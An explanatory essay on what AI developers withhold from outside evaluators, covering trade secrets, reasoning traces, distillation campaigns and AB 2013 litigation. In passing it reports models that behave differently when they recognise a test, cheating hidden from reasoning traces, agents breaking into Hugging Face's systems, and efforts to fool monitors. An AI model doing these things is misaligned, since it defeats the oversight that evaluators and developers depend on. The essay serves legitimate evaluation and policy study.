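# Why AI developers withhold information from outside evaluators

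## What outside evaluators ask to see, and the reasons given for refusing

AI developers, the companies that train the most capable ("frontier") models, test those models for dangerous capabilities and unwanted behaviour. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI are the best known. They also let some outside evaluators test their models. An outside evaluator is a person or organisation outside the company that tests its models or reviews its claims about their safety. Some are nonprofits, such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology. Faculty is a business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and the UK's AI Security Institute is part of government. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, estimates that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide.

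Evaluators usually give a model questions or tasks and judge what it does, but they may also review a developer's risk reports or test its safeguards. In the autumn of 2026, METR tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and reviewed two sections of an Anthropic risk report. A METR employee also spent three weeks with a colleague from the nonprofit Redwood Research looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents.

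Most of this work requires context, meaning everything besides the model's answers that helps an evaluator interpret a test, including how the developer trained the model, what its own staff found, and what its internal documents contain. Developers share some of this context and withhold the rest. NPR reported that no law requires them to admit evaluators at all, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators working inside a company should see. What evaluators see therefore depends on negotiation and on the reasons developers give for refusing.

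### Why a test score can mislead

A model that fails nine out of ten tasks on a test of hacking skill may lack the skill, but it may also have refused the tasks because of its safety training, had its answers blocked by a filter, or been given poor tools by the evaluator. OpenAI itself says in its advice on third-party evaluations that today's models use tools and work through many steps, so performance depends on the environment and the surrounding setup as well as on the model. A low score can therefore be a false negative, where the test misses a dangerous capability. A high score can also be a false positive if the evaluator had no time to rerun a faulty test.

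Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, quoted by NPR, wrote that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate models "in contexts where they believe they are not being watched". A test of the finished model also reveals little about what happened earlier. In July 2026 agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluator that wants more access, so it has an interest in making this argument, but its point about timing is still valid.

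Before answering, many models write out their working in what researchers call a reasoning trace or chain of thought. Evaluators read traces to find out why a model did something, for example whether it failed a task or chose not to try. How reliable this evidence is depends on how the model was trained. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score covers only the result, training puts no direct pressure on the wording of the trace. If the developer also marks down traces that mention cheating, the model could learn to cheat without mentioning it. Two models could then have the same scores and traces that don't mention cheating, but only one set of traces would be good evidence. An evaluator cannot tell the two apart without knowing whether training rewarded or punished what the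 model wrote in its traces.

### The kinds of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what an evaluator can receive into access to the model, information about the model, and time.

Evaluators can have three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they can send queries and read outputs. These may include raw reasoning traces (neither summarised nor edited) or answers from a "helpful-only" version that has not been trained to refuse. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model gave to each word it produced, and some ability to train the model further on the evaluator's own data. White-box access lets evaluators see all the internal states. Each step makes results more reliable but also gives evaluators more information that they could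 leak. For instance, an evaluator who sees the word probabilities may be able to work out details of the model's size and architecture.

Information about the model covers its training data, the configuration in which the developer deploys it, the developer's internal evaluations, and its safety measures. Charnock and colleagues set out minimal, substantial and comprehensive levels of disclosure for each. For internal evaluations, minimal disclosure consists only of assertions, such as a yes or no on whether internal results conflict with the evaluator's, while comprehensive disclosure includes complete reports and transcripts. The question about rewards for reasoning traces also concerns information about the model, but their list doesn't name it. The closest item, listed under safety measures, is the techniques a developer uses to keep traces faithful to the reasoning that produced the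 answer.

Time is the third category, and evaluators often get little of it. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, according to Charnock and colleagues, and NPR found that SecureBio got four business days with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after agreeing on five. A short evaluation also limits what evaluators can do with the other access and information they receive. For example, if a developer waits until the last day to say that it never scored reasoning traces, the evaluator has no time to check this by comparing traces from checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training.

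Evaluators now ask for much of all three. In an October 2026 proposal quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR said that outside researchers would ideally have access to code and infrastructure, including training code, comparable to an employee's. Some of this is starting to happen. In November OpenAI agreed to a four-month pilot in which six people from Apollo will work inside the company. One of the subjects in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is whether training gives models an incentive to subvert human control. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Apollo will see the results of reinforcement-learning runs "with available reasoning traces and rewards". Evaluators need this material to settle the question about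 traces, although much depends on how much of it is available.

### Three separate decisions

When a developer keeps something back it may be making any of three decisions, and arguments about access often run them together.

A developer may withhold information from the public but share it with an outside evaluator. Anthropic cut five passages from the public version of its February 2026 risk report, but METR had a version that included them, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

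A developer may withhold some information even from evaluators who can use its internal systems. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information (chiefly confidential exchanges with lawyers) or the model's architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters story.

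A developer may also share information with an evaluator but restrict what the evaluator publishes. Anthropic, OpenAI and several evaluators were still negotiating such restrictions in October 2026. An earlier example is METR's public report on GPT-5, the model OpenAI released in August 2025. Lucas Sato of METR later said that METR had removed details of an "assurance checklist" (statements about the model that METR had asked OpenAI to confirm or deny), some longer extracts from reasoning traces, and some context around an interim report. He added that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone. Readers can't check that claim, but they do know from his list what kind of material was removed.

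On the question about traces, a developer could leave the subject out of the report it publishes with a new model, refuse to answer an evaluator, or answer and then have the answer struck from the evaluator's report. In all three cases, the public finds nothing on the subject. But an evaluator who was refused an answer has to guess, while one who got an answer can reach a sound conclusion, even though outsiders cannot fully check it. Evaluators therefore press for the right to describe the limits of their own work. Apollo calls OpenAI's agreement on that right an essential part of the pilot.

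### The stated reasons

The table gives one documented statement for each of the main reasons. The audience matters as much as the reason itself.

| Reason | Who stated it, and when | About what material | To which audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Anthropic, October 2026 | Commercially sensitive information, "like compute or training information" | The public |
| Hazardous information | Anthropic, October 2026 | Safety-related information that malicious actors could use | The public |
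| Security | OpenAI, November 2026, in terms that Mother Jones quotes | Anything Apollo might ask for in its pilot | The evaluator |
| Legal exposure | OpenAI, September 2026, in principles for outside assessment | Access in general, which is to stay within legal limits | Evaluators |
| Staff time | Charnock and colleagues, January 2026; researchers, not a developer | Deeper or longer access of any kind | Developers, evaluators and policymakers |

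The first two statements come from Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The principles come from OpenAI's September post, which Punto Informatico summarises in *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*. Staff time is the practical reason on the list, because someone at the company has to set up secure access and oversee the evaluators.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities, has no row of its own. The fear is that a rival could do this with raw reasoning traces. OpenAI's terms with Apollo allow OpenAI to withhold material on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risk or the protection of intellectual property. The terms don't mention distillation by name, though OpenAI could presumably treat it as an intellectual property concern. Fear of distillation could also explain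 the removal of the longer trace extracts from METR's GPT-5 report, but Sato listed the cuts without giving a reason for each.

Many of the reasons developers give evaluators for withholding information were first given to the public or to customers. Anthropic, for example, says trade secrets prevent it from publishing everything relevant to its safety work, and that it gives evaluators deep access for this reason. Commercial sensitivity is then an argument for access, yet Anthropic also withholds the model's architecture from METR, and OpenAI may cite intellectual property to Apollo. Developers also apply limits written for customers to evaluators. A company may show paying users a summary of a reasoning trace because any of them could be a competitor, but an evaluator who has signed a non-disclosure agreement has agreed not to pass on what it is shown.

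The reasons still have some force when a developer gives them to an evaluator, but something further has to go wrong before any harm occurs. A rival can read what a developer publishes, but it needs a leak, a theft or a person who changes sides to get what the developer showed only to an evaluator. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said Anthropic and OpenAI feared that evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to competitors. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who works for several developers might unintentionally carry know-how between them. They judge leaks unlikely but give no measured rate.

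Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, accept that many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential, and conclude that independent auditors should examine them in private. Companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the specialists they hire to attack their computer systems. The comparison is useful, but several of the paper's authors work for evaluators, who stand to gain from wider access.

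### How to weigh a reason

Four questions help to sort a strong reason from a weak one, and all of them concern a particular item and a particular evaluator.

"Trade secrets" is too broad a reason to show what harm would follow from disclosure to a particular evaluator. If METR learned that a developer had penalised certain remarks in reasoning traces, and this leaked, a competitor would learn about one training choice. If METR instead received the full code that computes the rewards, a leak could harm the developer much more.

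Withholding information may not prevent the harm if competitors already know it or could work it out from the public product. Withholding does more good when the evaluator would have the only copy outside the company.

Information is material if it could change the evaluator's conclusion. An evaluator can often do without the exact size of a model, but may need to know whether the developer trained on the content of the traces, because a finding that relies on clean traces may not hold if the developer did.

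Finally, something narrower than the training code may meet the evaluator's need. The developer could answer the question in writing, let the evaluator read the relevant records on company premises, or run an agreed check and share only the result. METR has worked with combinations of this kind. For its review of a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, the company supplied existing internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. A developer that refuses all such options needs a stronger reason than one that refuses only to hand over the code.

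## Trade secrets in training methods, architecture and data

In 2020 OpenAI published the size of its GPT-3 model and a breakdown of the data it had used for training. Three years later it published neither for GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model as a Transformer, the standard design for language models, trained to predict the next piece of text in public and licensed data and then adjusted using human ratings. It gives no further details about the architecture, hardware, computing power, dataset or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

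Both reasons concerned publication. OpenAI also wrote that it planned to show further technical details to more third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. It didn't name the third parties or set a date, so outsiders can't tell from the passage whether OpenAI carried out the plan. Since then, developers have shared some technical details with evaluators and withheld others. METR, for example, has seen a compute estimate that a developer redacted for the public, but Anthropic's 2026 access terms for METR exclude the model's architecture.

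The secrecy around GPT-4 seems to have worked fairly well against people with no inside information. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) complains that OpenAI left out almost everything needed to understand the design. Its two estimates of the amount of training text, based on what OpenAI had published, were about 28 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and, under assumptions it describes as more realistic, about 2 trillion. A competitor that had hired OpenAI staff might have done better.

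### What the law protects

Under the U.S. Code (2021), any type of business, scientific or technical information can be a trade secret, including methods, processes and computer code. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures to keep such information secret", and the information must have economic value because other people don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. *18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Three*, an archived entry in a U.S. Department of Justice manual on criminal cases, calls this definition "very broad".

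The legal definition of a trade secret still excludes a good deal of information. *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, divides the definition into three tests: the information is actually secret, the owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret, and its value comes from the secrecy. A training technique that every large developer already uses would fail the first test, however carefully one of them guarded it. Owners don't register trade secrets, so usually nobody outside the company examines the claim until there is a lawsuit.

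The measures a company takes to protect a trade secret need only be reasonable. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a court filing about the company's training data, describes some examples. All xAI employees sign confidentiality provisions. They can open only the datasets that their role requires, and their access ends when the project no longer requires it. The company also runs exercises that simulate security breaches. xAI's engineers have to see the data to train on it, but xAI doesn't think this stops the data from being a trade secret.

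The same logic applies to outsiders who accept a duty of confidence. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court said that an owner loses the property right by disclosing a secret to people who have no obligation to protect it. Monsanto had given a federal regulator health and safety data on its pesticides, and the Court held that the company could still claim a property right in data it submitted when the law promised confidentiality. xAI relies on this case and also cites court orders protecting AI training data during lawsuits, including a copyright suit against OpenAI. Such orders typically let the other side's lawyers examine the material but not pass it on. xAI treats the orders as evidence that the data is valuable, but they also suggest that a company can show a secret even to an opponent without losing it.

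A developer therefore doesn't forfeit a trade secret by showing it to an evaluator who has signed a non-disclosure agreement. Showing it without a contract, or with careless controls, could weaken the developer's legal position, because a court might later find that it hadn't taken reasonable measures to protect the secret. This is a good reason to insist on a contract and restricted access, but a poor reason to refuse altogether. Even with a contract, if an evaluator leaks the information and the whole industry learns it, the developer can sue for damages but can't make the information secret again.

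### xAI's challenge to California's disclosure law

xAI's filing belongs to a lawsuit over a California law known as AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies that offer generative AI to Californians must post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. The law lists 12 categories of information, among them the sources of the data, its size, whether it includes personal information and whether the developer cleaned or modified it.

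xAI sued in December 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), it called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public". The US constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation. xAI argued that trade secrets are property, that the owner's right to exclude others is the core of that property, and that California would destroy the right by forcing xAI to publish. It claimed trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes, and its methods for cleaning and refining them. It also argued that the law compelled speech and was too vague.

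In March 2026 US District Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block California's AI data disclosure law while the case continues. CNA's *xAI loses bid to halt California AI data disclosure law* reports that he found xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win. According to an account reposted by SoylentNews, he wrote that xAI's trade secret argument offered general claims about the importance of datasets and "frequent abstractions and hypotheticals", without explaining how the required disclosures would harm the company. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out that the ruling didn't settle whether the law is constitutional.

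xAI appealed. At a hearing on 18 November, the Ninth Circuit judges appeared sceptical of its case and cited their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had published no decision by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported.

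*xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have already posted quite general summaries of their training data. If California accepts these, xAI will struggle to argue that the law forces developers to reveal anything valuable. xAI has posted a limited summary of its own, which it says contains no trade secrets, but it fears the state will demand more.

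AB 2013 concerns disclosure to the public, so even a complete victory for xAI would not decide what a developer can show an evaluator in private. Part of xAI's argument, on balance, supports disclosure to evaluators. xAI says that consumers can't do much with technical details about datasets and that only competitors have the expertise to use them. Bernal doubted this, since a consumer might want to know whether a model had trained on medical data before relying on it for medical questions. But even if xAI is right, its objection doesn't apply to evaluators, who have the necessary expertise and don't sell competing models.

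Bernal's complaint about abstractions is also relevant to evaluators, because a developer that refuses to share "training information" is grouping together at least four kinds of secret (architecture, training method, data and compute). Each would cause different harm if leaked.

### Architecture

Architecture is the design of the network, including how many layers of computation it has, how wide they are and how they connect. A rival that learned the design could copy an efficient arrangement without paying for the experiments that led to it. Even knowing only the model's total size would help a rival estimate what the model costs to run.

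The product may reveal part of the model's design. Charnock and colleagues' warning about showing evaluators word probabilities applies equally to customers who can see them, because either group might use them to work out the width of the model's internal state. Most of the architecture is harder to recover.

Evaluators can run most capability tests without knowing a model's training methods, architecture or data. The main exception is interpreting reasoning traces, which depends on the architecture. A standard Transformer passes each token up through a fixed stack of layers. Later tokens can draw on the results of earlier ones, but only by carrying them further up the stack. Only the token the model has just written goes from the top back to the bottom. If the stack has 100 layers, the model can do at most 100 layers of computation in sequence before it has to write something down. Longer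 reasoning has to pass through text that an evaluator can read, although that text may be misleading or incomplete.

A developer could instead build a model that feeds its internal state back into its first layer. If the model ran through its 100 layers 50 times before writing a token, it could do 5,000 layers of computation in sequence without writing any text. An evaluator who found no sign of planning in its traces would then have much weaker evidence that the model had not planned.

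To tell these cases apart, an evaluator needs an upper limit on the length of the chain of computation the model can do between written tokens. The developer could give this limit without revealing how wide the layers are, how they connect or how many parameters the model has. METR may therefore lose little from Anthropic's exclusion of architecture if Anthropic provides this limit, but quite a lot if it doesn't.

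### Training method

The general outline of training is public. xAI explains in a public court filing that engineers first train a model on a huge amount of varied data, then use reinforcement learning and a smaller, better dataset to improve particular abilities. The value is in the details, such as which tasks the developer used, how it scored them, the order of the stages and the settings it chose. Records of failed experiments are also valuable, because a rival could use them to avoid using computing time on ideas that had not worked.

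Evaluators mainly want to know what the developer rewarded, including whether the reward depended on what the model wrote in its reasoning traces. They may also ask whether the developer trained the model on tasks that closely resemble their tests. A developer could answer most of these questions in a sentence or two without telling a rival much about how to build a better model.

A developer may be wrong about its own training. Suppose a bug sent the trace as well as the final answer to a program that was meant to grade only the answer. Staff could tell the evaluator in good faith that they had never scored the traces. To find the bug, somebody would have to look at the code that passes the model's text to the grader. This code is more sensitive than a written answer, but it is a small part of the training code. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only some members of an audit team see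 certain information, on the company's premises and under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement, and this code seems a suitable candidate.

### Training data

xAI's filing makes the commercial case for secrecy in the most detail. If competitors learned which sources it uses, xAI argues, they would immediately acquire the ones they lacked. Its example is legal text. Many developers might collect judgments from court websites, but one that also used less obvious sources, such as the legal site Justia or the Government Publishing Office, could train a better legal model. The size of the datasets would help competitors judge what they were missing, and the cleaning methods would show them which data xAI considers most useful.

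This is plausible, at least for the data sources. The name of an unusual dataset is easy to pass on in a sentence, a rival could act on it within days, and xAI might never find out how the rival learned it. A broad description, such as "licensed medical journals", would do much less damage.

Evaluators need to know about the data partly because a model may have seen the test questions during training. For its GPT-4 report, OpenAI ran each exam with and without the questions that had appeared in the training data, and reported the lower score. It also discovered that parts of BIG-bench, a public collection of test tasks, had accidentally got into the training data, so it left BIG-bench out of its results. An outsider with only the finished model could have suspected the overlap but not confirmed it.

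Evaluators may also ask whether the developer removed dangerous material, such as certain papers on viruses, from the training data. A model trained without those papers could fail a biology test because it lacked that knowledge, then do much better once a user supplied them.

A partial answer would often be enough in both cases. The developer could describe the categories it removed, or search its data for the evaluator's questions and report how many it found. But the search would require the evaluator to trust the developer with its questions, which many evaluators keep private so that developers can't train on them.

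### Compute

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Rivals can use the figure to estimate roughly what the developer spent, and they learn more by comparing it with the model's performance. If a model performs unusually well for its compute, its developer has probably found a more efficient method, and competitors know to look for it.

For an evaluator, a large increase in compute is a warning that the new model may be able to do things its predecessor could not, and that the old tests may be too easy. Evaluators don't need the absolute figure to see this, as OpenAI's report on GPT-4 shows. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by fitting the formula L(C) = aC^b + c to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. In the formula, C is the compute, L is the loss, and a, b and c are constants. The prediction was accurate.

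In the published graph, OpenAI set GPT-4's compute to 1 and showed the smaller models' compute as fractions of it. If K is GPT-4's secret compute and x is a model's fraction of it, that model's compute is C = xK. Substituting this into the formula for loss, L = aC^b + c, gives L = (aK^b)x^b + c. Readers can estimate b, which governs how quickly the loss falls as compute grows, and c, the loss that remains however much compute is used. They can't recover K, because it appears only in the product aK^b and they don't know a.

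A developer could give evaluators the same kind of ratio, such as that a new model used four times as much compute as the last one. If evaluators need to know whether the model has crossed a legal threshold, a yes or no would be enough. Ratios are less useful for comparing models from different companies, unless the companies agree on a common reference point.

### Other ways for secrets to get out

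These secrets could reach a competitor in several ways besides through evaluators, including through employees who change jobs. California, where many of the largest developers are based, voids most non-compete clauses, the contract terms that stop employees from joining a rival, so an engineer can leave one developer and start at another within days. The duty to keep trade secrets still applies, but it is difficult to enforce. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports on a suit in which xAI accused OpenAI of obtaining confidential information from former xAI employees. The judge found that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used any such information, and didn't let xAI revise its complaint again because it had already done so once. The former employees may still have taken secrets with them, but the dismissal suggests how hard it is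 for a developer to get a remedy once employees have left.

Contractors and suppliers also know some of the secrets. xAI says developers buy ready-made datasets and license others. The seller knows what it sold and to whom, and may well offer the same data to a competitor. Companies that write or grade training examples also learn what kinds of tasks a developer is working on.

Some developers publish their methods. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a technical report describing the architecture of its V3 model, the amount of training text and the computing time. Competitors can read the report to learn how to build a large mixture-of-experts model, in which only part of the network works on each token. An American developer can hardly claim the same technique as a trade secret, though it could claim its own improvements.

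These routes weaken the case for secrecy only for information that has already got out through them. A developer may have an unpublished technique that only a dozen people know, none of whom has left, and showing it to an evaluator would add a real risk of exposure. The company also has a choice about admitting evaluators that it doesn't have when its engineers resign.

### What evaluators carry between developers

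The best argument for caution is that an evaluator could pass on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people carry in their heads and may be unable to write down, without copying a file or deliberately breaking a promise. This makes it hard to dismiss the risk that Charnock and colleagues raise about evaluators who work for several developers.

Suppose an evaluator reads one developer's training code and learns that a method that looked promising failed. Months later, she reviews a second developer's plan that depends on the same method. She does not mention the first company, but she asks more sceptical questions than she otherwise would, and the staff notice. Even a routine question, such as whether the second developer has tried a particular way of scoring reasoning traces, may lead its researchers to guess that another company has tried it.

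A non-disclosure agreement is less useful for protecting what an evaluator remembers than for protecting documents. Under the Ninth Circuit's instruction, facts that an employee has memorised can be trade secrets, but personal skills are treated separately. In practice, it is hard to distinguish memorised facts from better judgement. Access logs don't help much either, because they record which files the evaluator opened, not what she remembers.

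An engineer who changes employers is likely to take more confidential knowledge with him than an evaluator does. He may have spent years on the training code, and his new employer hires him to do the same work. An evaluator usually sees part of the system for a few weeks to write a report about risk. However, she may go back and forth between competitors, while an engineer normally stays for a while after moving, so her knowledge of each company is more recent.

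To reduce the problem, Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between the industry and auditing, in either direction. An access agreement can also bar evaluators from working inside two developers at once. Charnock and colleagues mention "least privilege" access, under which evaluators see only what their task requires. This probably helps most with tacit knowledge, because it limits what evaluators can learn and later pass on.

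Limiting each evaluator to one developer would protect trade secrets, but it is difficult in such a small field. It would also lose some useful experience, because an evaluator who has worked with several developers is more likely to notice when one of them gives an odd answer or skips a check that the others perform. The case for separation is stronger when an evaluator reads large parts of the training code than when she receives only short answers about what training rewarded or how long the model can compute without writing anything down.

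## Reasoning traces and the risk of distillation

Reasoning traces are easier for a rival to exploit than most trade secrets. The rival can train its own model to imitate the traces, while most other secrets are useful only after its engineers have understood them and built something with them. Developers therefore have a reason to guard traces even when the traces contain no information about the architecture or the training code.

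### OpenAI's reasons for hiding o1's traces

In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced that users would see a model-written summary of each reasoning trace instead of the raw text. OpenAI cited user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring the traces as factors in the decision.

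OpenAI used "monitoring" to mean watching the traces for signs that a model was, for example, manipulating the user. This works only if the model writes freely, so OpenAI said it could not train the model to follow its policies or please users in the traces. But a model that writes freely may write things a company doesn't want its customers to read, so OpenAI hid the traces.

OpenAI didn't explain what it meant by competitive advantage. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Willison (2024) took it to mean stopping other companies from training their models on o1's reasoning. He was unhappy with OpenAI's decision to hide the reasoning, because people who build software on these models could no longer see how the model had handled a complicated prompt.

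All three reasons concerned users, and the statement doesn't mention evaluators. User experience is irrelevant to an evaluator. The monitoring reason, if anything, favours giving evaluators access, since they look for the same warning signs OpenAI wanted to look for. (However, if evaluators published embarrassing extracts, a developer might be tempted to train its next model to write more presentable traces.) Only competitive advantage is a reason to keep traces from evaluators, and its strength depends on what a rival could do with leaked traces.

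### How distillation works

In distillation, engineers train one model, called the student, to copy another, called the teacher. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Developers object when a competitor uses their model as the teacher without permission.

The competitor collects prompts in an area where it wants to improve, such as mathematics or programming. It sends them to the teacher, saves the resulting traces and answers, and may discard poor examples. It then trains the student on the saved text. The student predicts the next token from a prompt and the first part of the teacher's text, and training adjusts the student to make the teacher's actual token more probable.

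This reduces the student's loss on the teacher's text:

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

Here x is the prompt, and y_1, y_2 and so on are the tokens of the teacher's trace followed by its answer. θ stands for the student's adjustable numbers, and p_θ is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token. The sum runs over all the tokens. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss (using natural logarithms). If training raises the probability to 0.9, the token adds only 0.11.

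To see what a trace contributes, call the trace r and the answer a. The loss then splits into two parts:

L(θ) = −log p_θ(r | x) − log p_θ(a | x, r)

The first part trains the student to write the working, and the second trains it to get from the working to the answer. A competitor that has only answers can minimize −log p_θ(a | x), which trains the student to produce the answer directly from the question.

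For hard problems, a student model can learn much more from a trace than from an answer. Every answer in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high school students, is a whole number from 0 to 999. The answer gives the student model the right number but almost no information about how to find it. A trace for the same problem might contain 5,000 tokens in which the teacher model tries an approach, notices a mistake and starts again. A student model that learns to work this way can do so on problems the teacher model never saw. The competitor could find many of the answers in published answer keys, but not the traces.

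### What experiments show

Even a small number of traces can make a difference. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had a Google model, Gemini Flash Thinking, write a trace and an answer for each. They chose 1,000 of these for quality, difficulty and variety, dropping any question that either of two existing models could solve and favouring long traces. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an openly available model with 32 billion parameters, on the 1,000 examples. Training took 26 minutes on 16 specialised chips.

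The student solved 8 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME before training and 15 afterwards. The teacher solved 18. The student improved even though Muennighoff and colleagues' grading system accepted only 53.6% of the training solutions as correct, so it apparently learned more from the way the teacher worked than from its answers.

The choice of examples mattered a lot. With 1,000 traces picked at random from the pool, the student solved 11 problems. With all 59,000, it solved 16, but a difference of one problem could easily be chance.

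Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the student model's original training had already included a lot of reasoning, and that the 1,000 traces merely activated the ability. If they are right, a small set of traces helps most when the student has the knowledge but hasn't yet learned to reason at length. Many of the leading developers' competitors now have their own reasoning models, so they would probably gain less from another thousand traces.

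Larger sets of traces can improve a model more. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek used its R1 model to generate 800,000 training samples and trained several smaller open models on them. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on the same AIME. A model of that size that DeepSeek trained directly with large-scale reinforcement learning scored 47.0%, according to the case study in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). This result explains much of the commercial worry, because a developer pays for the reinforcement learning that produces good traces, and a competitor with those traces can skip much of that work and still end up with a better small model.

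Final answers alone are a poor substitute for reasoning traces when training a student model. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) compared small students trained on full traces, on traces rewritten to be hard to learn from, and on final answers only. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a student with 1.5 billion parameters got 74.9% right after training on full traces, 13.6% after rewritten traces and 6.1% after answers only. On MATH, a harder set, the figures were 44.2%, 13.7% and 10.4%. These gaps may exaggerate the value of traces, because training on answers only can teach a student to stop writing out its working, which makes it perform worse than before training.

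Traces written after the answer is known are also less useful. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared students trained on traces a teacher wrote without knowing the answer with students trained on traces it wrote after seeing the answer. The teacher often stated an answer it had seen early in the trace instead of deriving it, and students trained on those traces scored 16.2 percentage points lower on a mathematics test. A competitor that can only get a teacher to justify known answers therefore has worse training material than one with the raw traces.

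The evidence is less clear on whether showing only answers or short summaries prevents copying. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) examines this question to encourage stronger defences. If competitors can learn a lot from what customers already see, withholding raw traces from evaluators gives developers less protection.

### The campaigns developers reported in 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 150,000 of these exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic says that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished responses, that Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces, and that MiniMax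 concentrated on programming and the use of software tools.

Google had published a similar account eleven days earlier. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning instead of a summary. Google says it recognised the attack as it happened and protected the traces. On 30 September OpenAI reported a campaign against its own models, which it had first seen in early July. According to *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators sought "protected reasoning" by interacting with OpenAI's models, without breaking into its databases.

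These counts come from the companies themselves and measure how much the campaigns requested or collected, not how much the competitors' models improved. The companies also have a stake in the subject. Anthropic, for instance, uses its figures to argue for controls on exports of advanced chips to China, and warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. US agencies have since made broader accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six Chinese companies and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. This gives the companies' claims some support, though the agencies probably relied partly on what the American developers told them.

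Defences against these campaigns may be improving. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut distillers' data harvest by around 90 to 99%. Semafor reports that OpenAI uses machine learning and human reviewers to spot users who try to extract reasoning or who generate large amounts of training data.

The campaigns Anthropic describes went through commercial accounts and resellers, so withholding traces from an established evaluator would not have stopped them. But Anthropic also says distillers often set up fraudulent accounts through its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, so a developer can't trust everyone who claims to be a researcher. It can easily confirm that METR or the UK's AI Security Institute is genuine, but a new evaluator with no published work is harder to check.

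### How many traces an evaluator collects

Suppose an evaluator has a suite of 228 software tasks and runs the model six times on each, because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The evaluator would collect 228 × 6 = 1,368 traces. The number of runs is an assumption; one run per task would produce 228 traces, and ten would produce 2,280.

| Set of traces or exchanges | Size | Compared with the evaluator's 1,368 |
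|---|---|---|
| Selected examples used to train s1 | 1,000 | 0.7 times |
| Evaluator's suite, six runs per task | 1,368 | 1 |
| Prompts in the campaign Google reported | over 100,000 | 73 times |
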